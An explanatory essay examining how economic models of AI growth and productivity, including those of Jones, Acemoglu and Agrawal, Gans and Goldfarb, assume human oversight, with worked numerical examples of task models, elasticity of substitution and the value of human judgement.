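# Human oversight as an assumption in economic models of AI

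## What oversight means and how a task model handles it

Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) usually work with models, small sets of equations that describe how people and machines together produce goods, services and new ideas. They use these models to forecast output, wages and growth. Many of the models assume that people stay in charge of the machines. Some economists argue openly for this assumption, but often it is just part of the model's set-up, for example as a task that only labour can do, and shapes the forecast without further discussion.

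People now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026), a growth economist at Stanford, argues that this is because computers invert matrices (a routine calculation in statistics and engineering) at lightning speed, while "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert". This is hard to dispute as a description of the last fifty years, because people chose the problems that computers solved. Applying it to AI assumes that people will keep making those choices, which the history of faster calculation doesn't settle.

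Jones does not present the arrangement as permanent. In the same essay, Jones considers what happens if machines can perform every task a human can, and concludes that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the essential tasks whose scarcity limits total output however well the other tasks go. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) described giving an OpenAI reasoning model a problem that had taken a couple of hours at the whiteboard, which the model solved in five minutes. Jones had picked that problem, but the talk also described a future in which AI tells researchers which experiments to run next, a kind of decision that the later remark leaves to people.

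### Direction, checking and accountability

"Human oversight" has a standard meaning in writing on AI safety. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as the mechanisms through which humans monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. This definition suits a paper about human overseers but is awkward for economics, because it means a machine can never do the job, however well it performs. Defining oversight by its function, as the work of directing AI, checking what it does and answering for the result, leaves open whether a machine could do it.

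*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives an office example that helps to separate these parts. The head of a research group uses an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself) to handle her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, and it gets through dozens of items an hour.

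Direction, which some writers call steering, means deciding what the agent should do and what counts as success. For example, the group head rules that students come before journalists and that nothing about unpublished work goes out. Checking, or verification in many papers, means finding out whether the agent did the work correctly. Somebody reads the log on Friday and discovers that the agent turned down an invitation the group head wanted. Accountability means bearing the legal or financial responsibility. If a reply breaches a confidentiality agreement with a sponsor, the university may have to pay, whether a person or the agent wrote it.

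The division of oversight into direction, checking and accountability is a little untidy. Baum and colleagues start from Sheridan's list, from his work on human factors, of five things the supervisor of an automated process does: plan, teach the machine the plan, monitor, intervene, and learn for next time. Planning and teaching are direction, and monitoring is checking. Intervening is both, since a person who stops the agent has found a fault and is also giving a new order. Baum and colleagues add accountability, which isn't on Sheridan's list. They treat it as a moral duty to answer for the agent regardless of fault, which is broader than the legal and financial accountability that matters for costs.

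Economists have reason to model the parts of oversight separately because they grow differently with the volume of work. One rule about unpublished results covers ten thousand messages as well as ten. Checking grows with the number of messages, unless the checker only samples them. Accountability may take no working time until something goes wrong, and a university can cover the losses from a great many messages provided the possible losses stay small. A model that treats oversight as a single block of labour growing in step with output makes an assumption about how each of these parts grows.

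### The task model

In a task model, output comes from many tasks, each done by people or by machines, whichever is cheaper. The version in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, is about as simple as such a model gets. For any task i, with the symbols slightly simplified:

Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ

Here K is capital, which includes the computing resources that run AI ("compute"), L is labour, and a and b measure how much of the task one unit of each can do. The plus sign makes capital and labour perfect substitutes, so a contract checked by a machine is as good as one checked by a person, and only the cost differs. If capital rents for r and labour earns w, the firm uses the machine whenever r/a is no higher than w/b. Suppose a clerk earns £40 an hour and checks eight contracts an hour, so each contract costs £5. The firm won't use an AI system that checks contracts for £12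 each, but it will use one that does so for £2, even if that system is slower.

How the tasks then combine into total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is high, a firm short of one task can make do with more of another, but when σ is below 1, no amount of one task makes up for the lack of another. Tasks are complements when each raises the value of the other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones use the stricter term "gross complements" for tasks when σ is below 1.

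These equations treat oversight like any other task. Checking a contract has its own a and b, just as typing one does. To keep people checking contracts permanently, an economist has to set a to zero for that task or let it grow too slowly to matter. The assumption about human oversight is therefore a parameter choice, which the economist can change to see how the results change.

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the approach to a 1961 paper by Champernowne. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, built it into a model of a growing economy, in which only countries with high productivity adopt labour-saving machines. The model implied that labour's share of income should fall towards zero, which had not happened. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, addressed this by adding new tasks. In their model, automation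 makes it cheaper to produce with labour, which encourages firms to create new work for people. An earlier draft, *The Race between Machine and Man* (2015), responds to the old comparison of workers with horses by arguing that humans, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new, complex tasks. Nakamura and Zeira likewise let new jobs appear for those who build and take care of the machines. Taking care of machines is close to oversight, and the model assumes that people do it. The framework does not require this assumption. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as data accumulate, and the economy approaches full automation if σ is below a threshold set by how fast the returns to data diminish.

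### Execution and oversight in numbers

Take an economy with two tasks, execution (E) and oversight (O), of equal weight:

Y = [½E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½O^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 this reduces to Y = 2/(1/E + 1/O). At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, and its limit is Y = √(E × O). Let E, O and Y all start at 1.

Now AI multiplies execution by 100 while people do the same amount of oversight as before. At σ = 0.5, output rises from 1 to 2/(0.01 + 1), or 1.98, and further gains in execution can never raise it above 2. At σ = 1, output rises tenfold and has no ceiling as execution grows.

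If oversight also grows a hundredfold, machines must be supplying the increase, because the human workforce won't grow that much. Output then rises 100 times whatever the elasticity σ is, though σ matters a great deal when one task stays fixed.

| σ | Execution ×100, oversight fixed | Execution unlimited, oversight fixed | Both ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 100 |
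| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | no ceiling | 100 |

Equal weights probably overstate oversight's share of production. If oversight has a weight of 10 per cent and σ = 0.5, output can rise to at most ten times its starting level, and the hundredfold gain in execution multiplies it by 9.2. With a weight of 1 per cent, the same gain multiplies output by 50. A pessimistic forecast can therefore rest on either of two separate claims, that tasks are poor substitutes for each other or that oversight is a large part of production.

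Machines may take over only part of oversight. To model this, we can keep σ at 0.5 and divide the oversight half equally among direction, checking and accountability, each of them essential. If execution and checking grow a hundredfold and the other two stay fixed, output rises to 2.9 times its original level. If direction also grows a hundredfold, output rises to 5.7 times that level, and if accountability does too, it rises to 100 times. Most of the gain comes with the last part, which is why growth accelerates slowly in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. It also means that we would learn little about the total gain in output from knowing only whether machines can do the checking.

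In the case with oversight fixed, an extra unit of oversight becomes almost four times as valuable at σ = 0.5, and ten times as valuable at σ = 1. If pay rises in proportion, the clerk's £5 check costs nearly £20 at σ = 0.5, and the £12 AI system becomes the cheaper option. Nakamura and Zeira describe the same mechanism in Zeira's model, where mechanising some tasks raises wages in those that remain, which makes further automation worthwhile. An economist who holds human oversight fixed therefore needs to explain why nobody can replace it despite the growing incentive to do so.

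Nobody has measured how low σ is for oversight. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline. They cite a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 and recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7, but these measure substitution between capital and labour across whole industries or economies, which in their model puts an upper bound on σ between tasks. They also point to computers, whose share of factor income in American private business fell from about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s to 3.0 per cent even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if σ is below 1. This is decent evidence that tasks in general are complements, but it is little help in judging, for example, whether careful direction can make up for thin checking, or whether better execution reduces the need for either.

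Bottlenecks can also remain after human oversight ends. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, reported in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of economic inputs, and GDP rises by 19 per cent. The two-task formula gives the same number if half the economy becomes unlimited and σ is 0.2. Deciding and checking are cognitive labour, so AI has presumably taken them over too, and the remaining inputs limit output. A forum post, *Comment on Barnett 2025*, discusses a similar exercise with work that people can do remotely, about 34 per cent of tasks. Increasing that work a thousandfold multiplies output by 300 at σ = 10 and by between 1.5 and 3 at σ = 0.5. Much oversight happens at a desk and would be in that 34 per cent, so once it is automated, the next bottleneck may be physical.

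### Four questions for any model

The example suggests what to ask of a model of AI and the economy:

1. Which input does the overseeing? It may appear as labour, as "judgement" or "verification", or only in the data, if the measurements come from workplaces where people were checking.
2. May a machine supply that input? Sometimes an equation rules it out, sometimes a definition does.
3. How essential is it? This depends on σ and on the weight.
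4. What changes if a machine does supply it?

In Jones's remark, people do the deciding, though a machine may eventually take it over. Deciding is a weak link and therefore essential. If machines take it over, growth can accelerate, provided they also take over most of the other weak links.

The second question involves three claims that people tend to confuse: that AI can oversee, that it oversees reliably, and that people choose to let it.

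The first is the weakest. An AI system that reads another system's report and returns a verdict does the task of checking in the sense that it produces an output, but the value of the verdict depends on its reliability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), which treats human checking as the scarce input, warns of false confidence because a checker with the same priors as the system it checks tends to share its blind spots. In the two-task example, a hundred times as many checks of that sort would raise O much less than a hundredfold.

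It isn't obvious that people pass the same test, though they need to. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one agent action after another stop paying close attention. Green (2022), cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), surveyed 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people largely cannot perform the functions the policies give them. A tired reviewer who approves everything is still paid and still appears in the model as labour, but does almost no real checking. At least some of the time, the right comparison for a machine overseer is this reviewer rather than an attentive expert.

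Whether people choose to keep a human in a task is separate from whether a machine can do it. Jones noted in the San Francisco talk that a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet people still prefer to watch humans play. Oversight work such as contract checking has little entertainment value, so taste probably matters less there than law and caution. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a practitioner from the energy industry wanted a human "in the loop" at the start, with some elements moving later to a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. In a defence case from the same study, national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, so the looser arrangement is unavailable however good the technology becomes. In the task model, such a law has the same effect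 as setting *a* to zero. But a legislature can repeal the law, so a forecast that runs for decades depends on guesses about both politics and machines.

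## Acemoglu's productivity estimate: savings measured with people still checking

The best-known cautious forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP, or output per unit of all inputs combined) by 0.66 per cent over ten years, which is less than 0.1 per cent a year. GDP would grow a little more, by about 1 per cent over the decade according to MIT Sloan, because firms also invest in new equipment.

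The equations in Acemoglu's task model don't reserve checking for people. Human oversight enters the estimate through the data, because the cost saving comes from experiments in which a person told the AI what to do and decided what to keep.

### From task savings to the whole economy

The method rests on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. If some activity becomes slightly cheaper, TFP rises by that activity's share of GDP times the proportional cost saving:

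TFP gain = GDP share of affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

If tasks worth 5 per cent of GDP become 10 per cent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.5 per cent. The elasticity σ doesn't appear in this calculation because firms in the model already allocate their resources optimally, so they gain almost nothing more by reallocating them after a small change. After a large change they may gain a good deal, and the result then depends on σ.

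Acemoglu based his estimate of the share of tasks that AI could affect on *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which classifies 19,265 tasks from an American database of occupations. The paper counts a task as "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without loss of quality. Acemoglu used a version of the paper's data that grades how much of each task AI could do, in steps of a quarter. He set every task graded at half or below to zero and weighted the rest by wages, which gave 19.9 per cent of GDP.

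Using AI won't be profitable in all of these tasks. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of the tasks exposed to computer vision, and Acemoglu applied the same percentage to the other exposed tasks. By this estimate, the tasks that firms could profitably automate account for 4.6 per cent of GDP.

The labour cost saving of 27 per cent is the average from two experiments, one with a 40 per cent gain in speed and the other with a 14 per cent gain. Labour makes up 53.5 per cent of costs in the exposed tasks, so the saving in total cost is 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives the productivity estimate of 0.66 per cent.

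### A person at every screen

The 40 per cent comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, in which Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks such as press releases and delicate emails. Half of them could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less. Graders who didn't know which group had written each piece gave the ChatGPT group higher marks. The 14 per cent comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), who studied customer-service staff with an AI tool that suggested replies, which they could paste into the chat. The staff resolved problems faster, although the most skilled fifth didn't speed up.

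Acemoglu writes that people used ChatGPT's drafts "with some verification and modification". In a third experiment, Peng and colleagues (2023) had programmers use GitHub Copilot, and Acemoglu notes that humans still had to do the planning, debugging and checking. He left the experiment's 55.8 per cent gain out of the baseline because Copilot had trained extensively on that sort of task; including it raises the TFP estimate to 0.89 per cent. He adds in a footnote that the experiment couldn't show a firm managing with fewer workers, because every participant had a task to do. The design therefore ruled out saving the whole labour cost.

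In the writing experiment, checking seems to have taken up little of the time people still spent. A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first output unedited. The 53 per cent who said they edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and their editing didn't improve their grades. Spread over the whole group, that is under two minutes of the 16 they still needed. If we remove those two minutes, the time saving rises from 41 to 47 per cent and Acemoglu's TFP figure from 0.66 to about 0.75 per cent. This is a rough calculation, since people may also have read the text before pasting it. Presumably they spent the rest of the time reading the assignment and writing prompts, and a fifth of the group did the task without ChatGPT.

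Many jobs need more checking than this. The writing tasks didn't call for precise facts, and Noy and Zhang expect fact-checking to reduce the savings in real work. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls this the "verification tax". By his account, the net gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it. Frey thinks the customer-service tool did well partly because its standardised replies were easy to evaluate. He contrasts this with the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion with fabricated citations that its own reviewers missed and opposing counsel caught.

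If checking the facts in a press release takes five minutes, the time saving in the writing experiment falls to 22 per cent and the TFP gain to 0.44 per cent. So the human presence in these experiments can bias Acemoglu's estimate in either direction. Keeping a worker on every task limits the saving, but the workers checked so little that the saving may still be too large for jobs where mistakes are expensive.

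### Taking the person out

If AI did the affected tasks from instruction to final check, the firm would save the whole labour cost. The saving in total cost would rise from 14.4 to 53.5 per cent, and the TFP gain to roughly 2.4 per cent. This assumes that the AI costs almost nothing to run, that its work is as good as a person's, and that taking responsibility for its mistakes costs nothing. It also applies Hulten's theorem, which is exact only for small changes, to a large one. With σ at 0.5, which Acemoglu considers plausible, a full calculation gives about 3.0 per cent, so the approximation makes little difference here.

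That is 3.7 times the published figure but still modest, because these tasks make up only 4.6 per cent of the economy. A large estimate would also require including more tasks.

There is some reason to expect AI to pay for itself in more tasks if nobody has to supervise it. Where AI now only assists, a firm saves about a quarter of the wage to set against the cost of the system, and without supervision it would save the whole wage. How many more tasks is guesswork, but Svanberg and colleagues' scenarios for falling AI costs provide some shares to try: 30 per cent of exposed tasks after ten years if costs fall by 10 per cent a year, about 50 per cent if they fall by 22 per cent a year, and about 80 per cent if they halve every year.

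| Case | Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes of fact-checking added | 23% | 18% | 0.44% |
| Published estimate | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Editing after pasting removed | 23% | 31% | 0.75% |
| No person in the task | 23% | 100% | 2.4% |
| No person, AI pays in more tasks | 30% | 100% | 3.2% |
| No person, AI pays in more tasks | 50% | 100% | 5.3% |
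| No person, AI pays in more tasks | 80% | 100% | 8.5% |

The 23 per cent and the 27 per cent are a poor match, because Svanberg and colleagues asked where it pays to automate vision tasks, whereas the experiments measured how much AI helps people who keep doing the work. Acemoglu concedes that carrying the figure over is "not an innocuous step" and says he has no other source for it. If firms automate those tasks, they should save more than 27 per cent of the labour cost, but they would also have to pay for the systems. In a task that is only just profitable to automate, that payment uses up nearly all of the saving.

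The exposure figure could rise too. Acemoglu's cut-off excludes any task if AI can do only half of it or less, and in some of these tasks the rest may be supervision. Eloundou and colleagues gave their raters the example of an allergist prescribing antihistamines. The model can guess at diagnoses and write the prescription, but a human has to make the final decision. Both the human raters and GPT-4, which was also used as a rater, tended to have trouble where a rule or custom calls for human oversight, and Eloundou and colleagues consider the future need for such oversight hard to predict. The data already list some oversight as separate tasks, such as monitoring a computer system for potential problems, so the measure doesn't miss it entirely.

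### Is oversight hard to learn?

Acemoglu then cuts the estimate from 0.66 to 0.53 per cent to allow for tasks that will be hard for AI to learn. His easy tasks have an outcome that anyone can measure, such as whether an egg is boiled to the desired level or a subroutine works. Diagnosing a persistent cough is a hard task, because many things might have caused it and there is no large record of correct diagnoses to learn from. AI can only copy what doctors do, and without a measure of success it can't easily identify the good ones, so it will tend to perform like the average doctor. For hard tasks Acemoglu assumes a labour saving of 7 per cent instead of 27. He admits that nobody can know the real figure, since AI had barely affected such work. The cut to 0.53 per cent implies that a little over a quarter of the affected tasks are hard.

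Some oversight work is easy by this definition. Whether a cited case exists has a right answer, and developers can train a checker on documents with planted errors. Judging whether a diagnosis was sensible is about as hard as making it. Direction seems harder still. When the head of the research group puts students before journalists, she is deciding what success means. An AI that takes over the decision has no independent score to learn from, only her earlier choices and those of people like her. The distinction doesn't apply to accountability, because accountability isn't a skill.

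Even where oversight is hard for AI to learn, the savings could be large. An AI system that checks contracts no better than the average clerk, at a twentieth of the price, saves 95 per cent of the cost. Acemoglu's argument from average performance is a good reason to doubt that AI will do these tasks much better than people, but not that it will do them more cheaply. His case for delay is stronger, because developers who lack good data on outcomes will need longer to train a system that anyone trusts, and his estimate covers only ten years.

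### Higher estimates from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, about ten times his result. They take 60 per cent of tasks as exposed, from a study that classifies jobs by the abilities they require, and expect AI to be profitable in half of these as computing gets cheaper. They use a labour saving of 40 per cent and a labour share of 57 per cent. Their exposure figure is three times Acemoglu's, their profitable share is twice his, and their labour saving is about one and a half times his. The two papers therefore differ mainly over how many tasks AI will be used for, and much less over how much work it leaves to the person.

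The 40 per cent comes from the same three experiments. Aghion and Bunel include the programmers and raise the customer-service gain to about 25 per cent, because the staff got faster over their first few months with the tool. Their estimate therefore includes whatever checking the participants did, just as Acemoglu's does, and every task keeps its worker. If the whole labour cost were saved, their inputs would give 17 per cent over ten years, or 1.7 points a year. Their range with people still in place is already wide, from 0.07 to 1.24 points.

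They also tried a method that isn't based on tasks. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, annual growth rises by 1.3 percentage points. If it matches the effect of digital technology in America around 2000, the increase is 0.8 points. People directed and checked the work in both periods, so this method implicitly assumes human oversight.

Most later estimates also include a person checking the AI's work. The blogger himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か?*, quotes the abstract of a paper by three OECD economists, Filippucci, Gal and Schief, who expect productivity gains of 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year. Their first step follows Acemoglu in combining exposure to AI with measured gains on single tasks, so their estimate reflects whatever human checking took place in the underlying studies.

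*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a much larger gain, about 20 per cent over the decade. It draws on experiments in which people used AI for consulting, data analysis and management tasks, so the results again include any checking they did while working. From these it projects an average productivity gain of 175 per cent as models improve, and multiplies this by the 19.9 per cent exposure and a labour share of 57 per cent. It makes no reduction for tasks where using AI would cost more than it saves.

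This last multiplication looks wrong. Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving, and no cost can fall by more than 100 per cent. Someone who becomes 175 per cent more productive produces 2.75 times as much per hour, which cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64 per cent. With that saving, the formula gives about 7 per cent. Even if labour became free in every exposed task, the formula would give only 11 per cent.

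### The case for assuming present practice

Acemoglu can reply that a ten-year forecast should describe how firms will work, and that firms change slowly. He cites research on earlier digital technologies in which productivity stayed flat for at least 20 years while organisations adapted. He also notes that fewer than 1.5 per cent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, though that figure predates ChatGPT and is weak evidence about the 2020s. Removing the supervisor is a bigger change than giving workers a writing tool, because someone has to rewrite procedures and accept responsibility for the results. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings, review cycles and court dates. Automated checking would shorten the review cycles but not the wait for court dates.

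In *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (The Irish Times, 2024), Acemoglu said AI tools would have to automate roughly 40 per cent of a typical worker's tasks for him to be more impressed. If we put 40 per cent of GDP into his formula instead of 4.6 per cent, the TFP gain is 5.8 per cent with people still in every task and 21 per cent without them.

All this makes present practice a fair assumption for a central forecast. But Acemoglu calls 0.66 per cent a likely upper bound, which is harder to defend. An upper bound has to hold even if working practice changes, and his savings figure comes from people using the tools of the early 2020s. Over longer periods, the formula also omits what Jones and Tonetti identify as the key gain from automation, which comes from moving tasks from slowly improving labour to rapidly improving machines. If a person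 still has to check a task, only part of it moves to machines.

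## Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb: human judgement as the partner of machine prediction

In Acemoglu's estimate, people check the AI's work because people took part in the underlying experiments. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, model the human contribution explicitly and call it judgement. In their account, a decision requires a prediction of the state of the world and a judgement of what each action would be worth in that state. AI makes predictions cheap, which gives people more use for judgement and so raises its value.

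One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. A machine can estimate the chance of fraud, but unless the prediction is certain, the bank also has to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. Working that out is what they call judgement, and it takes time and effort. Judgement in this sense is mostly direction, because it settles what counts as a good outcome.

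### Two conditions and an operation

Suppose a patient has one of two conditions, each equally likely, and the hospital can operate or wait. Waiting is worth £6,000 to the patient in either case. Operating is worth £10,000 if the operation suits the patient's condition and nothing if it doesn't. Before anyone has thought about it, there is an even chance that the operation suits the first condition and, independently, an even chance that it suits the second. The figures are illustrative, but the structure is that of the 2019 model, except that judgement here requires a fee instead of time.

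Without more information, operating is worth £5,000 on average, so the hospital waits. An AI that identifies the condition perfectly from the scan does not change this, because there is still an even chance that the operation suits that condition.

The hospital can also pay a specialist £1,000 to work out whether the operation suits one condition. Without the AI, she doesn't know which condition the patient has. If she studies one and finds that the operation suits it, operating is worth £7,500 on average, because the patient may have the other. If she finds that it doesn't, the hospital waits. Her advice raises the average outcome to £6,750, a gain of £750, which is less than her fee. Studying both conditions isn't worth the money either. With the AI, she studies only the condition the patient has. Half the time the hospital operates and gets £10,000, and half the time it waits and gets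 £6,000, which averages £8,000, or £7,000 after her fee.

So at this fee the hospital gains £1,000 per patient from using the AI and the specialist together, but gains nothing from using either alone. The AI raises the most the hospital would pay for one of her assessments from £750 to £2,000.

This depends on how much judgement costs. If she charges more than £2,000, the hospital won't hire her and the AI's prediction is worthless. If she charges less than £500, the hospital would have her study the second condition whenever the first result was favourable, even without the AI. Lowering her fee further makes the AI less valuable, because the work it saves would cost less. Agrawal and colleagues prove more generally that prediction and judgement are complements while judging is slow, and substitutes once it is easy enough.

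The gain also does not necessarily go to the person whose predictions the machine replaced. A radiologist mainly tells another doctor what a scan probably shows, and the 2019 chapter leaves open whether the radiologist or someone later in the process is best placed to judge what to do about it.

### Which judgement gains, and who really decides

An earlier paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), qualifies the argument by distinguishing between spotting hidden opportunities and spotting hidden costs. Without a good prediction, a cautious decision-maker takes the safe option, and only discovering an opportunity would change that choice. With a good prediction, the same person takes the risky option more often, and then only discovering a hidden cost would change the choice. Better prediction therefore makes finding opportunities less valuable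 and finding hidden costs, which is close to checking, more valuable.

The 2018 paper also assumes that human attention is limited. The more kinds of decision a person monitors, the worse they judge each one, so the best policy is to monitor the decisions where judgement matters most and leave the rest to the machine, including some that human input would have improved. The person keeps formal authority over every decision, but the machine has "real authority" over those the person doesn't monitor. A model can therefore reserve judgement for people and still have machines make many of the decisions.

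### Where the assumption enters

In a footnote to their 2019 chapter, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write that "we assume that only humans can do judgment". They defend this in the main text by observing that an AI had no way to work out humans' utility function (a ranking of outcomes by how good they are). That defence is weaker now, because developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which is a way of estimating payoffs from human judgements.

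The basic model also assumes that knowledge of the payoffs disappears as soon as someone makes the decision, so the next patient with the same condition needs a new assessment. This assumption is less obvious but may matter as much. If the hospital could record the specialist's £1,000 assessment and apply it to a thousand similar patients, judgement would cost £1 per patient.

In discussing automation, Agrawal and colleagues argue that driverless cars are possible because somebody knows what a car should do in each situation and can program it to do that. They speculate that software will handle both common situations, where people already know the best action, and obscure ones, where nobody knows a better action than a default. People would judge the situations in between, provided the AI can recognise them.

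Suppose a hospital sees 100 kinds of case. AI can recognise 60 of them, and software has rules for 40 of those 60, so people judge the remaining 20. If AI learns to recognise 90, people judge 50, and in this sense better prediction creates work for human judgement. But if the hospital then studies those judgements and turns 45 of them into rules, people judge 5. The 2019 chapter mentions this possibility but doesn't model how judgements become rules.

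### Letting a machine learn the payoffs

Adding a second machine to the example shows how the footnote affects the result. The AI still identifies the patient's condition, and the new machine assesses whether the operation suits it. If the new machine is as good as the specialist, the hospital won't pay her more than the machine costs. Her maximum fee stays at £2,000 until the machine costs less than that, and then falls with the machine's price.

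A machine that makes mistakes is worth less. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, following its advice gains £1,500 per patient instead of £2,000, and at 80 per cent it gains £1,000. At 60 per cent, following its advice is no better than waiting every time. The table shows the most the hospital would pay the specialist to judge a case in place of the machine.

| Machine's cost per case | Machine always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
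|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| £1,500 | £1,500 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,500 | £2,000 |
| £500 | £500 | £1,000 | £1,500 |
| £100 | £100 | £600 | £1,100 |

The value of human judgement stops rising when the machine's advice is worth more than it costs. With a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, it stops rising at £1,500. Her fee can't fall below £500 however cheap this machine becomes, because she avoids its mistakes. She could also check the machine's advice. Her second opinion is worth £600 when the machine recommends operating and £400 when it recommends waiting.

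All of this assumes that the specialist is never wrong. Agrawal and colleagues concede that their model treats human judgement as accurate, although psychologists have documented its biases. If the specialist, like the machine, is right only 90 per cent of the time, the £500 premium disappears and she is worth exactly what the machine costs.

### Bicycles for the mind

In the later version of their theory, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb divide judgement into two abilities. The title refers to Steve Jobs's comparison of computers to bicycles, which both let people go further with less effort. In the model, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds. *Opportunity judgement* is the ability to notice that something could be better, and the process ends the first time the worker notices nothing to improve. *Payoff judgement* is the ability to know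 which action to take in a given state, such as which treatment to give for a diagnosis.

A designer with a 90 per cent chance of spotting the next improvement makes nine improvements on average, while one with a 50 per cent chance makes only one. If new software adds £100 to the net value of every improvement, it is worth £900 to the first designer and £100 to the second. Tools like this, called cognitive tools in the 2025 paper, therefore always complement opportunity judgement. They complement payoff judgement only if people who use them don't cut their own effort so much that they succeed less often.

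A little evidence supports the split. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024), who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The weaker debaters became clearer, while the stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as execution and the other qualities as judgement. This fits the theory, but the debaters used the tool themselves, so the experiment couldn't show whether AI would have judged well without them.

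In the 2025 paper, full automation means using a machine whose judgement someone fixed in advance. The machine's chance of spotting an opportunity is the human's chance multiplied by a number ρ between 0 and 1, and a second ρ scales payoff judgement in the same way. The "flexibility gap" is the amount by which ρ falls short of 1. The machine can never judge better than the person, and it judges as well only if ρ equals 1, which the paper calls "an ideal but typically unattainable case".

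Even a small gap sharply reduces the number of improvements, because the process ends at the first missed opportunity. With both numbers at 0.9, the machine has an 81 per cent chance of spotting the next improvement instead of 90 per cent, and it makes 4.3 improvements on average instead of nine. If each improvement is worth £100 when a person makes it and £90 when the machine does, and costs £60 of the person's time or £1 to run the machine, the machine still produces a slightly higher average gain after costs, £379 against £360.

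The paper then derives what it calls a paradox, that better tools can make full automation less likely because they make the people who use them more productive. If a better tool cuts the person's cost to £30, the person produces £630, which is more than the machine produces. But this assumes the gap stays the same as the tool improves.

| Case | Person with tool | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool, ρ = 0.9 | £360 | £379 |
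| Better tool, ρ = 0.9 | £630 | £379 |
| Better tool, ρ = 0.95 | £630 | £554 |
| Better tool, ρ = 0.99 | £630 | £801 |

In this example the paradox disappears once ρ passes about 0.965. The model takes ρ as given, so it can't be used to predict whether the gap will stay that wide. Catalini, Hui and Wu, who make human checking the scarce input in their model, also criticise the flexibility gap. According to the 2025 paper's introduction, generative AI provides aspects of both types of judgement, which is hard to reconcile with a gap that never narrows.

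### Skill and preference

Whether machines could take over judgement depends on what the word covers. Deciding whether to operate on a hospital patient requires knowing how patients with the same condition usually fare after the operation, a skill that a machine can learn from records of past operations. It also requires knowing how much this patient would mind a long recovery or some loss of hearing, and there the patient's own preferences determine the right answer.

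A machine can predict preferences too. It could learn from what earlier patients chose, and it may guess better than a hurried doctor. But the patient's own preferences still determine whether the guess is right. The hospital can let the machine make the guess, and even the decision, without changing whose preferences count. If the hospital let the machine's own goals override the patient's, it would be providing a different service.

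Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use "judgement" to mean both preference and skill. Their 2019 chapter refers to a human utility function, which is closer to preference. In 2018 they described judgement as intuition and drawing analogies in unfamiliar situations, which sounds like skill, and wrote that it was uniquely human "at the moment". They also explain how this could change. When a person overrides the machine because of a hidden cost, the override becomes data. With enough overrides, the machine can predict when such costs arise, and prediction replaces judgement.

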